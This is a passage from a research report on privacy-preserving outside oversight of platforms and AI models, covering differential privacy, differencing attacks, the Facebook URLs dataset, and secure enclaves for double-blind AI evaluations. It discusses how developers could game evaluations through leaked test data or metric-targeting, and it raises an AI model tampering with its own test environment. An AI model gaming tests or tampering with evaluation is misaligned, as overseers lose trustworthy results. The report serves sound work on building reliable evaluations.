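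| Latest known stage | First phase ended in November 2023 | Under development in mid-2026 | More than 200 projects by spring 2026 |

OpenSAFELY grew quickly because the government ordered organisations to take part. In March 2020 the health secretary used emergency powers to require them to process confidential patient information to protect public health. *OpenSAFELY*, a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million patients, describes this as its legal basis. A later government direction covers research on other subjects. Each GP practice remains legally responsible for its patients' data but must let approved users run queries, according to NHS England's wording in LMC's guidance for practices, *OpenSAFELY data extraction*.

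Some practical obstacles remained after the order. In January 2026 the service's oversight board noted that over 80% of practices had agreed to activate the version for wider research (OpenSAFELY, 2026), so almost a fifth had not. The next month, NHS England began accepting applications for research unrelated to COVID-19. In August its advisory group supported several, including a comparison of blood thinners for people with kidney disease (NHS England, *PAG minutes 11 August 2026*, 2026). The wider service is still a pilot, due to run until 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it (NHS England, *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*).

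OpenSAFELY also had money and cooperative data holders. The two suppliers worked for free, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), and public bodies and charities paid for much of the rest. The Wellcome Trust alone invested £17 million in an expansion to cover mental health treatment, according to the University of Oxford. In February 2026 NHS England introduced a charge for researchers of £25,000 per project, which OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* describes as an annual licence.

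The biggest difference from a social media platform is that the suppliers are not the subject of the research. A finding that one drug works better than another does not harm them, and they do not decide which studies go ahead. SafeInsights leaves much more power with the data holders. It promises them "full control" over studies, code and results on its website (SafeInsights), and its *Post-hoc/Secondary Analysis Study Lifecycle* lists "alignment with member priorities" among the criteria for approving a proposal. A homework company may reasonably prefer research that will improve its product, but a video platform with the same power could reject a study of self-harm videos as a low priority.

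OpenMined argues that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The pilot partly supports this argument for aggregate questions about existing logs, since two companies answered such questions without handing over any records. But a company can refuse questions it dislikes, so Beers and Toner want laws that require companies to accept important research. Under Article 40 of the DSA, a regulator could probably choose remote execution as the means of access for a vetted project. The company could then no longer veto the question, although it would still load the data and run the code.

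### What researchers give up

Checking slows research because somebody has to read the code, the results or both. Most checks of OpenSAFELY results take less than 30 minutes, and most requests get an answer within a week, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). With two checkers, each request takes about an hour of work. A researcher with direct access to data might easily run 50 small queries in a day, and checking them all would take more than a working week.

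OpenSAFELY keeps the work of checking outputs manageable by letting researchers view their aggregate results inside the secure environment before they request release. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* tells them to limit most requests to results that are ready for publication. In 2023 the median project had made only two requests, though many projects were still under way, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). A platform that adopted this arrangement would have to trust researchers with unchecked results.

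SafeInsights expects a study to take two to four months. Reviewing the proposal takes two to four weeks and reviewing the output takes one or two, while the code runs in minutes or hours. This is quick compared with the DSA, which gives regulators almost four months just to decide on an application. SafeInsights uses AI to help its partners review proposals, code and results, but people make every decision.

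Researchers usually begin by looking through the records, and odd cases often lead them to better questions. Mock data are a poor substitute for this. LinkedIn's mock data were smaller and tidier than the real data, and their values clustered around an average. The real data had long tails and many outliers, so code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems. The researchers had to learn about the real data from the results of repeated requests. Wagh and colleagues admit that the mock data were sometimes misleading, but say the researchers could not have run their queries without mock data.

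Content that a company has labelled badly is a harder problem. Meta's researchers had to look at samples of posts from unhappy teenagers' feeds to find what the company's screening tools had missed. An overseer using remote execution could run her own classifier on the posts, but she could not view them to see where it went wrong. For a study like Meta's, she would do better in a clean room where she could see the posts.

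The company can read an overseer's code and learn what she suspects before she has an answer. Applicants under Article 40 also have to disclose their purpose, but code reveals the exact test, including what counts as a harmful video and how many make a feed dangerous. The company could then prepare its public defence or improve the feed before a follow-up study. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. But a company that cannot read the code cannot check it for attempts to extract personal data, so it would need some other protection, such as a secure enclave that runs only code both sides have approved.

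OpenSAFELY, by contrast, publishes all its projects and research code, so outsiders can see what each team asked and check its analysis for errors. Under this arrangement, a platform would still learn what an overseer was asking, but if it also had to publish the requests it refused, outsiders could see which questions it had avoided.

**Comparisons between companies.** Code written for one company's data rarely runs on another's. OpenSAFELY could use the same code at both suppliers because its tools turn raw medical records into standard datasets. Social media platforms have no equivalent. One platform might count a view as soon as a video starts, and another after three seconds. Adding their figures together would produce a meaningless total, even with secret sharing. SafeInsights does not yet support studies across several learning platforms, according to its *Post-hoc or Secondary Research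 Guide*.

Even data from a single service can change meaning over time. In the 2009 data from ASSISTments, students moved on after three correct answers in a row. In the newer data that Zhang and colleagues used, teachers could change this rule, so students often practised a skill for longer. The columns are similar in both datasets, so a researcher who saw only the column names and some mock rows could not tell that the rule had changed.

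## How much can aggregate results reveal, and what does protecting them cost?

OpenSAFELY and TikTok's clean room both let researchers export only aggregates, on the assumption that a total over many people reveals nothing about any one of them. This holds for most single totals, but combining two can fully expose one person's data.

Suppose a researcher asks how many 13-year-olds in a TikTok dataset received at least 50 self-harm videos last month, and the answer is 212. She asks again, leaving out accounts opened on 3 March, and the answer is 211. If she knows that Léa is the only 13-year-old in the data who joined that day, she learns that Léa received at least 50 self-harm videos. If the second answer had been 212, she would have learned that Léa received fewer than 50. Comparing aggregate results in this way to learn about one person is called a differencing attack. If the answers were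 total minutes watched instead of numbers of people, subtracting one from the other would give Léa's exact viewing time.

The attack can happen even if every researcher is honest. Two teams could each publish one of the two numbers because their rules for excluding accounts differ slightly, and a classmate who read both papers could subtract one from the other.

### Thresholds and checkers

The traditional defence is a minimum cell size, which means the data holder withholds any figure based on fewer than, say, 20 people. For example, Ted reports in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that Facebook's pandemic maps of people's movements left out regions with fewer than 300 users. The rule prevents the crudest disclosures, but both totals in Léa's case are based on groups well above the minimum.

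A minimum count can fail to protect people even within a single table. Say a platform reports that 60 teenagers in four regions saw a video, gives 25, 21 and 11 for three of the regions, and hides the fourth figure because it is below ten. Anyone can subtract to find that the hidden figure is 3. To prevent this, the platform has to hide a second region's figure too, and researchers lose a number that was harmless by itself.

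Human checkers would notice the hidden 3. They can also catch problems no formula is designed to detect, such as a quoted post that someone could trace to its writer with a search engine. But they cannot compare each new result with everything anyone has already exported, because 10,000 exported figures form almost 50 million pairs, and some attacks combine more than two figures.

Checkers also cannot inspect a machine-learning model and see what it has memorised. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to work out whether a particular user, or one of her clicks, was in a recommender system's training data. Some of these attacks use only the system's lists of recommended items. They are unreliable, since a user may get similar recommendations just because other people share her tastes. Still, a researcher who exports a trained model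 from a clean room may also be exporting traces of individuals' data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy starts from the results instead of the records. It limits how much any one person's data can change what comes out, whatever else an attacker knows. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition:

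Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here *M* is the procedure that produces the results, using some random noise. *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ only in that one contains all of a single user's records and the other contains none. *S* is a set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every *S* and every such pair of datasets, in both directions.

In words, any result is almost as likely with Léa's data as without it. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At zero they are equal and the results can reveal nothing, while larger values allow more to leak. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance, often one in 100,000, for cases where this limit fails.

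Kifer and colleagues translate epsilon into an attacker's chances of success. Suppose an attacker tries to tell from the results whether Léa is in the data, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that she is. If Léa is in the data, the attacker has at most an *e*^ε × 5% chance of detecting her. That is about 8% when epsilon is 0.5 and 14% when it is 1. When epsilon is 3, the limit passes 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker's chance of detecting her.

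The guarantee does not cover what people can infer from general patterns. If a study finds that users who like certain pages tend to be gay, anyone whose likes are public is exposed, even if the study did not use their data.

The usual method for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The data holder adds to the count a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution, whose density, (ε/2) × *e*^(−ε|*x*|), peaks sharply at zero and falls equally on both sides. Adding or removing one user changes a count of users by at most 1, so it shifts the curve of possible results sideways by at most 1. That shift changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which satisfies the definition with a delta of zero.

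The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 when epsilon is 0.5. For a true count of 10,000, this is an error of 0.03%, which is negligible for social science. For a true count of 8, it is an error of 35%, and the published figure will fall between 2 and 14 in 95% of cases. Subtracting one total from the other no longer exposes Léa, because each total has its own noise. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 4, so a gap of 1 means almost nothing.

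### Spending the privacy budget

An attacker could ask the same question a thousand times and average the noise away, so the data holder has to set a limit, called the privacy budget, on the total privacy loss across all queries. In the simplest accounting, this total is the sum of the queries' epsilons. If 20 counts share a budget of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.025, and the standard deviation of its noise rises from 2.8 to 57. If the data holder instead allowed 0.5 for every count, the total would be 10, and one person's data could change the probability of some set of answers by a factor of 22,000.

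Simply adding up the privacy losses often overstates the total, and Kifer and colleagues note that more sophisticated accounting gives tighter totals. Researchers can also use less of the privacy budget by choosing their questions well. For example, a table that counts users at each of 20 ages uses no more of the budget than a single count, because each user appears in only one row.

Counting events requires more noise than counting people. If a researcher asks how many sad videos teenagers watched in total, one heavy viewer may account for hundreds of them. To protect that viewer completely, the data holder first caps each user's views at, say, 100 and ignores the rest. One person can then change the total by up to 100, compared with 1 in a count of people, so the noise has to be 100 times as large.

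| Query, with a total epsilon of 0.5 | Standard deviation of the noise | Error on a total of 10,000 | Error on a total of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of users | 2.8 | 0.03% | 35% |
| One of 20 counts of users | 57 | 0.6% | 7 times the total |
| One count of views, up to 100 per user | 283 | 2.8% | 35 times the total |
| One of 20 such counts of views | 5,657 | 57% | 707 times the total |

The cap also discards data from the users who watched the most. Researchers studying rabbit holes would do better to count how many teenagers saw at least 50 sad videos. Counting people requires no cap, and the noise is back to 2.8.

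Someone also has to decide who shares the budget. If all researchers share a single budget, the guarantee holds even if they pool everything they learn, but early projects may use up the budget before later ones begin. Separate budgets last longer but rely on contracts that forbid teams from combining their results. In the Christchurch Call pilot, LinkedIn used OpenDP's software to enforce a separate budget for each researcher.

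### The Facebook URLs dataset

Social Science One's main release was one of the first large tests of differential privacy in social science. *Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up* (Francis, 2020) describes Facebook's first design, from July 2018, which removed names, grouped users by state, week and five-year age band, and gave exact counts for links that at least 20 people had shared. Facebook switched to differential privacy after privacy experts objected that this kind of grouping gave no substantive guarantee.

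In September 2019 Facebook offered a stopgap version that left out users' age, gender and politics and added noise with a standard deviation of 200 to every count. Francis contacted the twelve funded research teams. The four that replied all said they were essentially unable to do the studies they had proposed.

The full version followed in February 2020. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. The dataset covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers, drawn from about a billion gigabytes of raw data. A row might show how many American women aged 18 to 24 with conservative leanings viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to a link in January 2018. The counts of views are exposure data, which King and Persily say no internet company had given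 academics before.

Facebook protected single actions instead of whole users. The two datasets in the definition differed by one action, such as Bob's click on one link, rather than by everything Bob had done. Facebook then added enough noise to give most people close to full protection. For each type of action, 99% of users had an epsilon of 0.41 or better, according to Ted's list, and across all types 96.6% had 1.69 or better. The most active users had less protection. Kifer and colleagues call this approach a "principled compromise" and warn that very active users may be the ones who most need privacy.

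The noise followed a bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution. For rarer reactions such as "wow", its standard deviation was about 10. Views needed far more noise, because an ordinary user sees thousands of links and the noise had to hide them all. The noise also grows when a researcher adds rows together. Outside the US, one link in one country had 651 rows over the first 31 months, one for each combination of three genders, seven age groups and 31 months. The noise in the sum of its "wows" therefore had a standard deviation of 10 × √651, or about 255. That is small for a link with 100,000 "wows" but larger than the whole count for a link with 200.

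Most rows were nearly empty because Facebook had to include every later month, even if nobody interacted with the link again. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* advises researchers to drop those months. Keeping only the first two months reduces the noise in the example from 255 to 65.

### Correcting for the noise

Noise makes some counts negative. Changing them to zero, as a careful researcher might, would inflate totals. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, each empty row would show an average of 4 "wows", so 1,000 empty rows would add 4,000 false reactions. Left unchanged, the negative counts cancel out the positive errors in a large sum.

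Regression requires a more elaborate correction. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, treat the noise as ordinary measurement error, which statisticians have studied for decades. Suppose a team wants to know whether links that make people angry also get more shares. The true number of angry reactions has a variance of 100 across links, and the noise adds another 100. Ordinary regression divides by the total variance, 200, and gives a slope half as steep as the real one. With several noisy variables, the estimated effect can even have the wrong sign.

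Because Facebook published the amount of noise, the team can subtract its variance and recover the right slope on average, but with a larger margin of error. King and Persily liken the corrected data to a large sample of the original. That is fair for questions about big groups, but the correction does not make individual rows reliable.

### What researchers learned from it

*Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) used the data to give the first description of which American users saw and shared different kinds of news on Facebook. *Cracking Open the EU Newsfeed* (2023) extended the method to France, Germany and Italy. *Measuring the ideology of audiences for web links and domains* used the noisy counts to estimate the politics of websites' audiences, and the estimates correlated above 0.87 with earlier measures.

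For the largest sites, the noise was negligible. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) tracked how liberals and conservatives used news from 2017 to 2020 and found the signal more than 100,000 times as strong as the noise. The gap between the news the two groups used widened twice, both times around a major change to Facebook's ranking, but the data could not show whether the ranking changes were responsible.

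For these results, Fraxanet and colleagues started with only the 2,629 most-viewed domains, the top 1%, because the noise would have been substantial below that level. Those domains accounted for over 77% of views, so the cutoff was sensible for a study of the news as a whole, but it would be a poor choice for an overseer looking for a new disinformation site with a few thousand readers.

Facebook's threshold for including links distorted the data more than the noise did. The dataset covered only links that at least about 100 people had shared publicly, a traditional threshold meant to keep out personal items such as private photo albums. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with the browsing records of a representative panel. In December 2018, fake news received 10% of clicks in Facebook's data but 2.5% in the panel's.

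To find out why, Allen and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the panel's links in Facebook's data and found 84% of the fake news links, 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. People share fake news publicly much more than they share shopping pages, so the threshold removed most of the ordinary links and made fake news look four times as common as it was. The exact ratio is uncertain, since only around 25 of the 1,000 links can have been fake news and the panel covered only desktop computers. But when they applied the threshold to the panel's own links, fake news rose from 2.5% to 7% of the total, so most of the gap seems to come from the threshold.

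Researchers can correct for noise because they know how much there is, but correcting for missing links requires a second source of data, which Facebook's dataset was supposed to make unnecessary. Allen and colleagues would prefer more noise and no threshold for including links. All these studies also depended on Facebook's counts being correct, but errors in those counts came to light in 2021.

### Who loses most

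A count of 8 gets the same amount of noise as a count of 10,000, so nearly all of the lost accuracy is in results for small groups. This most affects studies of minorities, rare harms and small countries, and these subjects are often the reason for oversight. King and Persily acknowledged that the protections obscured small groups and might make some valid questions impossible to answer. Thresholds have a similar effect. A false story in India reaches a threshold of 100 public shares much more easily than one in Estonia, so Allen and colleagues warn against using the data to compare fake news between countries.

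In the French team's sample of 20,000 teenagers, noise of 2.8 is negligible if one in ten is in a rabbit hole, because the true count is about 2,000. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the true count is about two, and the published count could easily be zero or five.

The noise can matter less than sampling error, though. A count from a random sample is already uncertain by roughly its own square root. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise equals this sampling error when the count is 8 and matters less for larger counts. If 20 counts share the budget, the two are equal at a count of 3,200. A team can therefore study quite small groups if it asks only one question, but not if it wants every result by age, region and month.

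Using more people's data also improves accuracy. If two million French teenagers use the service, a rate of one in ten thousand means 200 teenagers, and counting them over the full log would add the same noise of 2.8. Differential privacy therefore works better with everybody's records, but under European data protection law researchers are supposed to use as few as they can. When the analysis runs on the platform's own servers and the researcher sees only the noisy total, the full log is the better choice, because the answer is far more accurate and nobody outside the company reads any additional records.

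### Does a clean room need noise?

Facebook vetted researchers, required them to work with the noisy data on its own systems without downloading it, and reviewed their papers before publication to catch any user data that had slipped through. Francis argues that these safeguards made the noise unnecessary. He thinks the exact counts that Facebook first planned to release were better protected than most census data, and says the company could have merged any groups that were too small. He found no reported case of anyone maliciously re-identifying people in medical data shared under contract, though he admits that such attacks may go unreported.

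King and Persily had also thought that aggregation, vetting and audits would be enough. They accepted differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem" because Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and regulators seemed to find the method acceptable.

The case for adding noise rests on what can happen after results are published. Vetting covers the researcher, but anyone can read her paper, and two papers written in good faith are enough for a differencing attack. Contracts did not stop Kogan from passing on Facebook data. Kifer and colleagues point out that encryption does not help either, because it protects data during the calculation but does not limit what people can infer from the published answer.

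Both sides have commercial ties. Francis co-founded a company that sells a rival method of anonymisation, and a differential privacy researcher broke an early version of that method. Facebook paid four of the five people who wrote the Kifer guidelines as advisers and employed the fifth during early drafting, though the advisers kept editorial control. Francis also expected the US Census Bureau to back away from differential privacy, but the bureau used it for the 2020 census. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, think both enthusiasts and sceptics make valid points.

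Francis's argument is convincing about the data that researchers work with, but weaker about the results they publish. Facebook had to protect 10 trillion numbers because nobody knew which ones researchers would need, while a typical paper might contain 50. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy-Protected Data*, Evans, King and colleagues propose a system that runs each analysis on the original data, adds noise only to the answer, and corrects for bias. A clean room could similarly let researchers see exact figures inside and add noise only to what they export. The formal guarantee would be incomplete, since a researcher's choice of what to export would depend on the exact data she had seen.

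A human checker is probably enough for one vetted team with a few coarse results, and exact counts are very valuable if the harm is rare. If a service answers thousands of queries from many teams, checkers cannot keep track of how the answers could be combined, so adding noise is safer.

Somebody then has to choose epsilon, and OpenDP notes that few guidelines exist. Ted's list includes an epsilon of 0.1 for a release about Russian editors of Wikipedia and its sister projects, and one of 34.9 a month for each analyst who uses LinkedIn's tool for marketers. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) finds that companies' values vary more widely than academics' and that companies disclose too little about them. An overseer should not leave this choice to the company under investigation, since an epsilon of 0.01 gives even a single count noise with a standard deviation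 of 141, enough to hide 100 teenagers caught in a rabbit hole of content.

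## How can an evaluator and a developer run a test without showing each other their secrets?

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset, but the organisations that run a test together may also need protection from each other. Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 questions to test whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm. The developer won't hand over the model, because its weights were expensive to train and anyone with a copy can run it. The evaluator doesn't want to hand over her questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The model would then do well on the test but might still encourage self-harm when a teenager words a question differently.

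In practice, the evaluator is usually the one who reveals her secrets. She sends her test questions through an API that the developer runs, so they reach the developer's servers in readable form. The questions can easily leak into training data by accident, since companies train on huge quantities of text and may collect test questions along with the rest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models, which it describes as finding strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half.

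### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside tests of proprietary AI systems have to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods mostly protect the developer's. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the developer and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide.

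| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of safety measures | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps what she sees secure |
| Evaluator | Questions, methods and metrics | The exact model version, a version without safeguards, the model's internal workings, facts about its training |

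The developer wants to know that outsiders with special access aren't misusing it. The easiest way to check is to watch what they type, which exposes the evaluator's questions even though the developer has no need to read them.

Evaluators may have to hide their methods as well as their questions. Some Volkswagen cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let emissions rise at all other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Knowing the metric can be enough to cheat. If a developer knows that an evaluator measures only the share of harmful posts that a moderation system catches, it can raise the score by making the system flag almost everything.

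Some developers offer to keep no record of what certain customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs. Evaluators can rarely insist on better terms, because the tests are voluntary and the developer can withdraw. A badly written law could instead give evaluators the stronger position and put the developer's security at risk.

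Hiding the test from the developer raises two objections. The first is that nobody can tell whether a test is any good if its questions are secret. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators and that only sensitive tests should stay secret. The second is that developers know their own models best. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. They think independence is worth the time evaluators may waste rediscovering what the developer already knows.

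An evaluator and a developer could keep their secrets from each other without new technology by giving the questions and the model to a neutral intermediary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. But both sides would have to trust an intermediary with all their secrets. A secure enclave is an attempt to use a machine as the intermediary instead.

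### Inside a secure enclave

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider they do not fully trust. Each chip contains secret numbers from its manufacture, from which it derives a private key for signing. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. As Trask and colleagues describe it, a test between two organisations works like this:

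1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an employee of the cloud provider who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.
2. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
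3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for communication. The chip then signs an attestation report containing the fingerprints, the new public key and a random number that the evaluator has just sent. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and the random number, and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they have agreed to trust.
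5. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. A side that has already uploaded its files in encrypted form releases only the key at this point.
6. Both sides approve the test code. The enclave runs the model on the questions, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The side that rents the machine gains only one privilege, which is that it can switch the enclave off.

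Approving the code is hard when the code itself is secret. In a textbook example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can both read a short program that compares two numbers, so they can safely give it their balances. In a real test, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may both contain trade secrets, and neither side wants to approve code it cannot read.

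Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, provided the redacted parts use only operations from an approved list. Even the most closely guarded model consists largely of simple steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, which cannot send anything over a network. A program checks the redacted parts against the list, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that code she hasn't read cannot send her questions out of the enclave.

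The output also needs careful checking, because if both sides approved test code that returned the model's weights as its "result", the enclave would send the weights to the evaluator.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip's key signed a statement that software with certain fingerprints had loaded, and that the channel leads to that software. It does not prove that a test was private or fair.

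A fingerprint means little unless outsiders can check what produced it, so they need to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get exactly the same fingerprint. They do not all have to do this, because one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swap. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so everyone has to trust the chip's maker for that part. However, it is identical for every customer, which makes it hard to use against one particular evaluator.

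Attestation identifies the software that loaded, but it does not show that the software is free of security flaws, and what is running an hour later may be different. An administrator who can log in to the operating system can change the program after the chip has signed the report, so enclave software has to disable such logins. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable AI model tampered with its own test environment, the enclave would halt at once because the fingerprints would no longer match. This would require some form of continuous checking, since a report made at startup cannot show later changes.

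The report also cannot show that the developer loaded the same model the public uses, although *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results to help users check this.

### Two pilots

OpenMined first tried the process in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as a small-scale test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions. Each side kept its files on its own PySyft server and provided mock versions for writing the test code. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud.

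The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on the test and approving it. Participants asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that tells a web user that a connection is secure.

The pilot did not achieve mutual privacy because the evaluator could see the model's full architecture. Bucknall and colleagues criticised the pilot for this. The exposure was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a commercial model. Neither side had put a real secret into the enclave.

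The second pilot did use real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (27 August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The two evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

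| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI and, separately, Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased safety prompts, number undisclosed |
| Machine | NVIDIA H100 with AMD protection, on Microsoft's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 with Intel protection, on Google's cloud |
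| Time | 28 minutes | Undisclosed |

AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

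Trask and colleagues do not disclose how many prompts the evaluators used, what the pilot cost or how the model scored. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, but AVERI used only some of these. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public therefore learned that the method can run from start to finish on a real model, but not whether that model is safe.

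The encryption itself requires little extra computing. Trask and colleagues put the increase at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's own measurements, while Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, puts it at 5–7% for ordinary use. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

Google calls the model "frontier class", a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model had been generally available since July 2025, when Google described it as the fastest and cheapest in its family. Its weights were secret but worth far less than those of Google's newest models, so the pilot does not show that a developer would put its best model into an enclave.

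### How far did AVERI have to trust Google?

The technical report supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that code it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list ran inside the enclave, where the prompts were readable.

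Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, and somebody outside Google has validated how Google builds it. But Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running the promised software.

AVERI's protection against a deliberate leak rested partly on trust, but its protection against an accidental leak was much stronger. Prompts sent through an API enter the developer's ordinary systems, where somebody has to keep them out of logs and training sets. In the enclave, they would probably have leaked only if someone had written code to extract them or a serious flaw had exposed them. Accidental leaks are arguably the greater danger for most benchmarks, so the pilot was a real improvement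 on an API.

It is fair to criticise Google for supplying both the model and the cloud, but evaluators can avoid this arrangement. The 2024 pilot used another company's cloud, and its paper points out that anyone both sides trust could run the attestation service. But a developer may hesitate to load its best model in a rival's data centre, even encrypted.

The technical report has 30 authors, all from organisations that took part, and half of them work at Google. Google was also an early funder of PySyft, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. However, Brundage wrote that AVERI took no payment for the work, and AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. The report's openness about its gaps also counts in its favour.

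Work by a public body would help, and in March 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems when the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), names no developer and gives no test date.

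### Trusting the chip makers

With an enclave, users have to trust the companies that made the chips instead of the computer's owner. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a post by Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, makes this point about NVIDIA and AMD. The laboratory's demonstration also required trust in Microsoft, because it ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with closed-source code.

Someone with physical access to the machine can break the protection without the chip maker's help. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed this in October 2025, when they disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. This undercuts Trask and colleagues' argument that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys can run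 an AI model without protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers also forged a report with nonsensical fingerprints that received Intel's highest trust rating. The 2026 pilot relied on Intel's and NVIDIA's protections. Its technical report acknowledges that leaked keys would break the system, but does not discuss TEE.fail.

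SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Both companies say their enclaves are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger whom the data centre's locks and guards can keep out, but it is much less reassuring when the company under test owns the data centre and employs the guards.

Nothing suggests that Google attacked its own enclave, and Google would have risked a scandal to learn some test questions for a cheap, year-old model. If a failed test could keep a developer's most valuable model off the market, the developer would have a stronger motive to attack, and the evaluator should insist on a machine to which the developer has no physical access.

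Other attacks need no physical access. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. Researchers found several weaknesses of this kind in earlier enclaves, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues think these discoveries helped the technology mature. They also warn that in large groups of GPUs, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many.

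Enclaves are still useful. A developer can simply read questions sent through its API, but to read questions protected by an enclave, it would have to plan and carry out an attack that an insider might later expose. Enclaves are therefore easier to justify as an addition to contracts and independent hosting than as a replacement for them.

### Beyond a fixed set of questions

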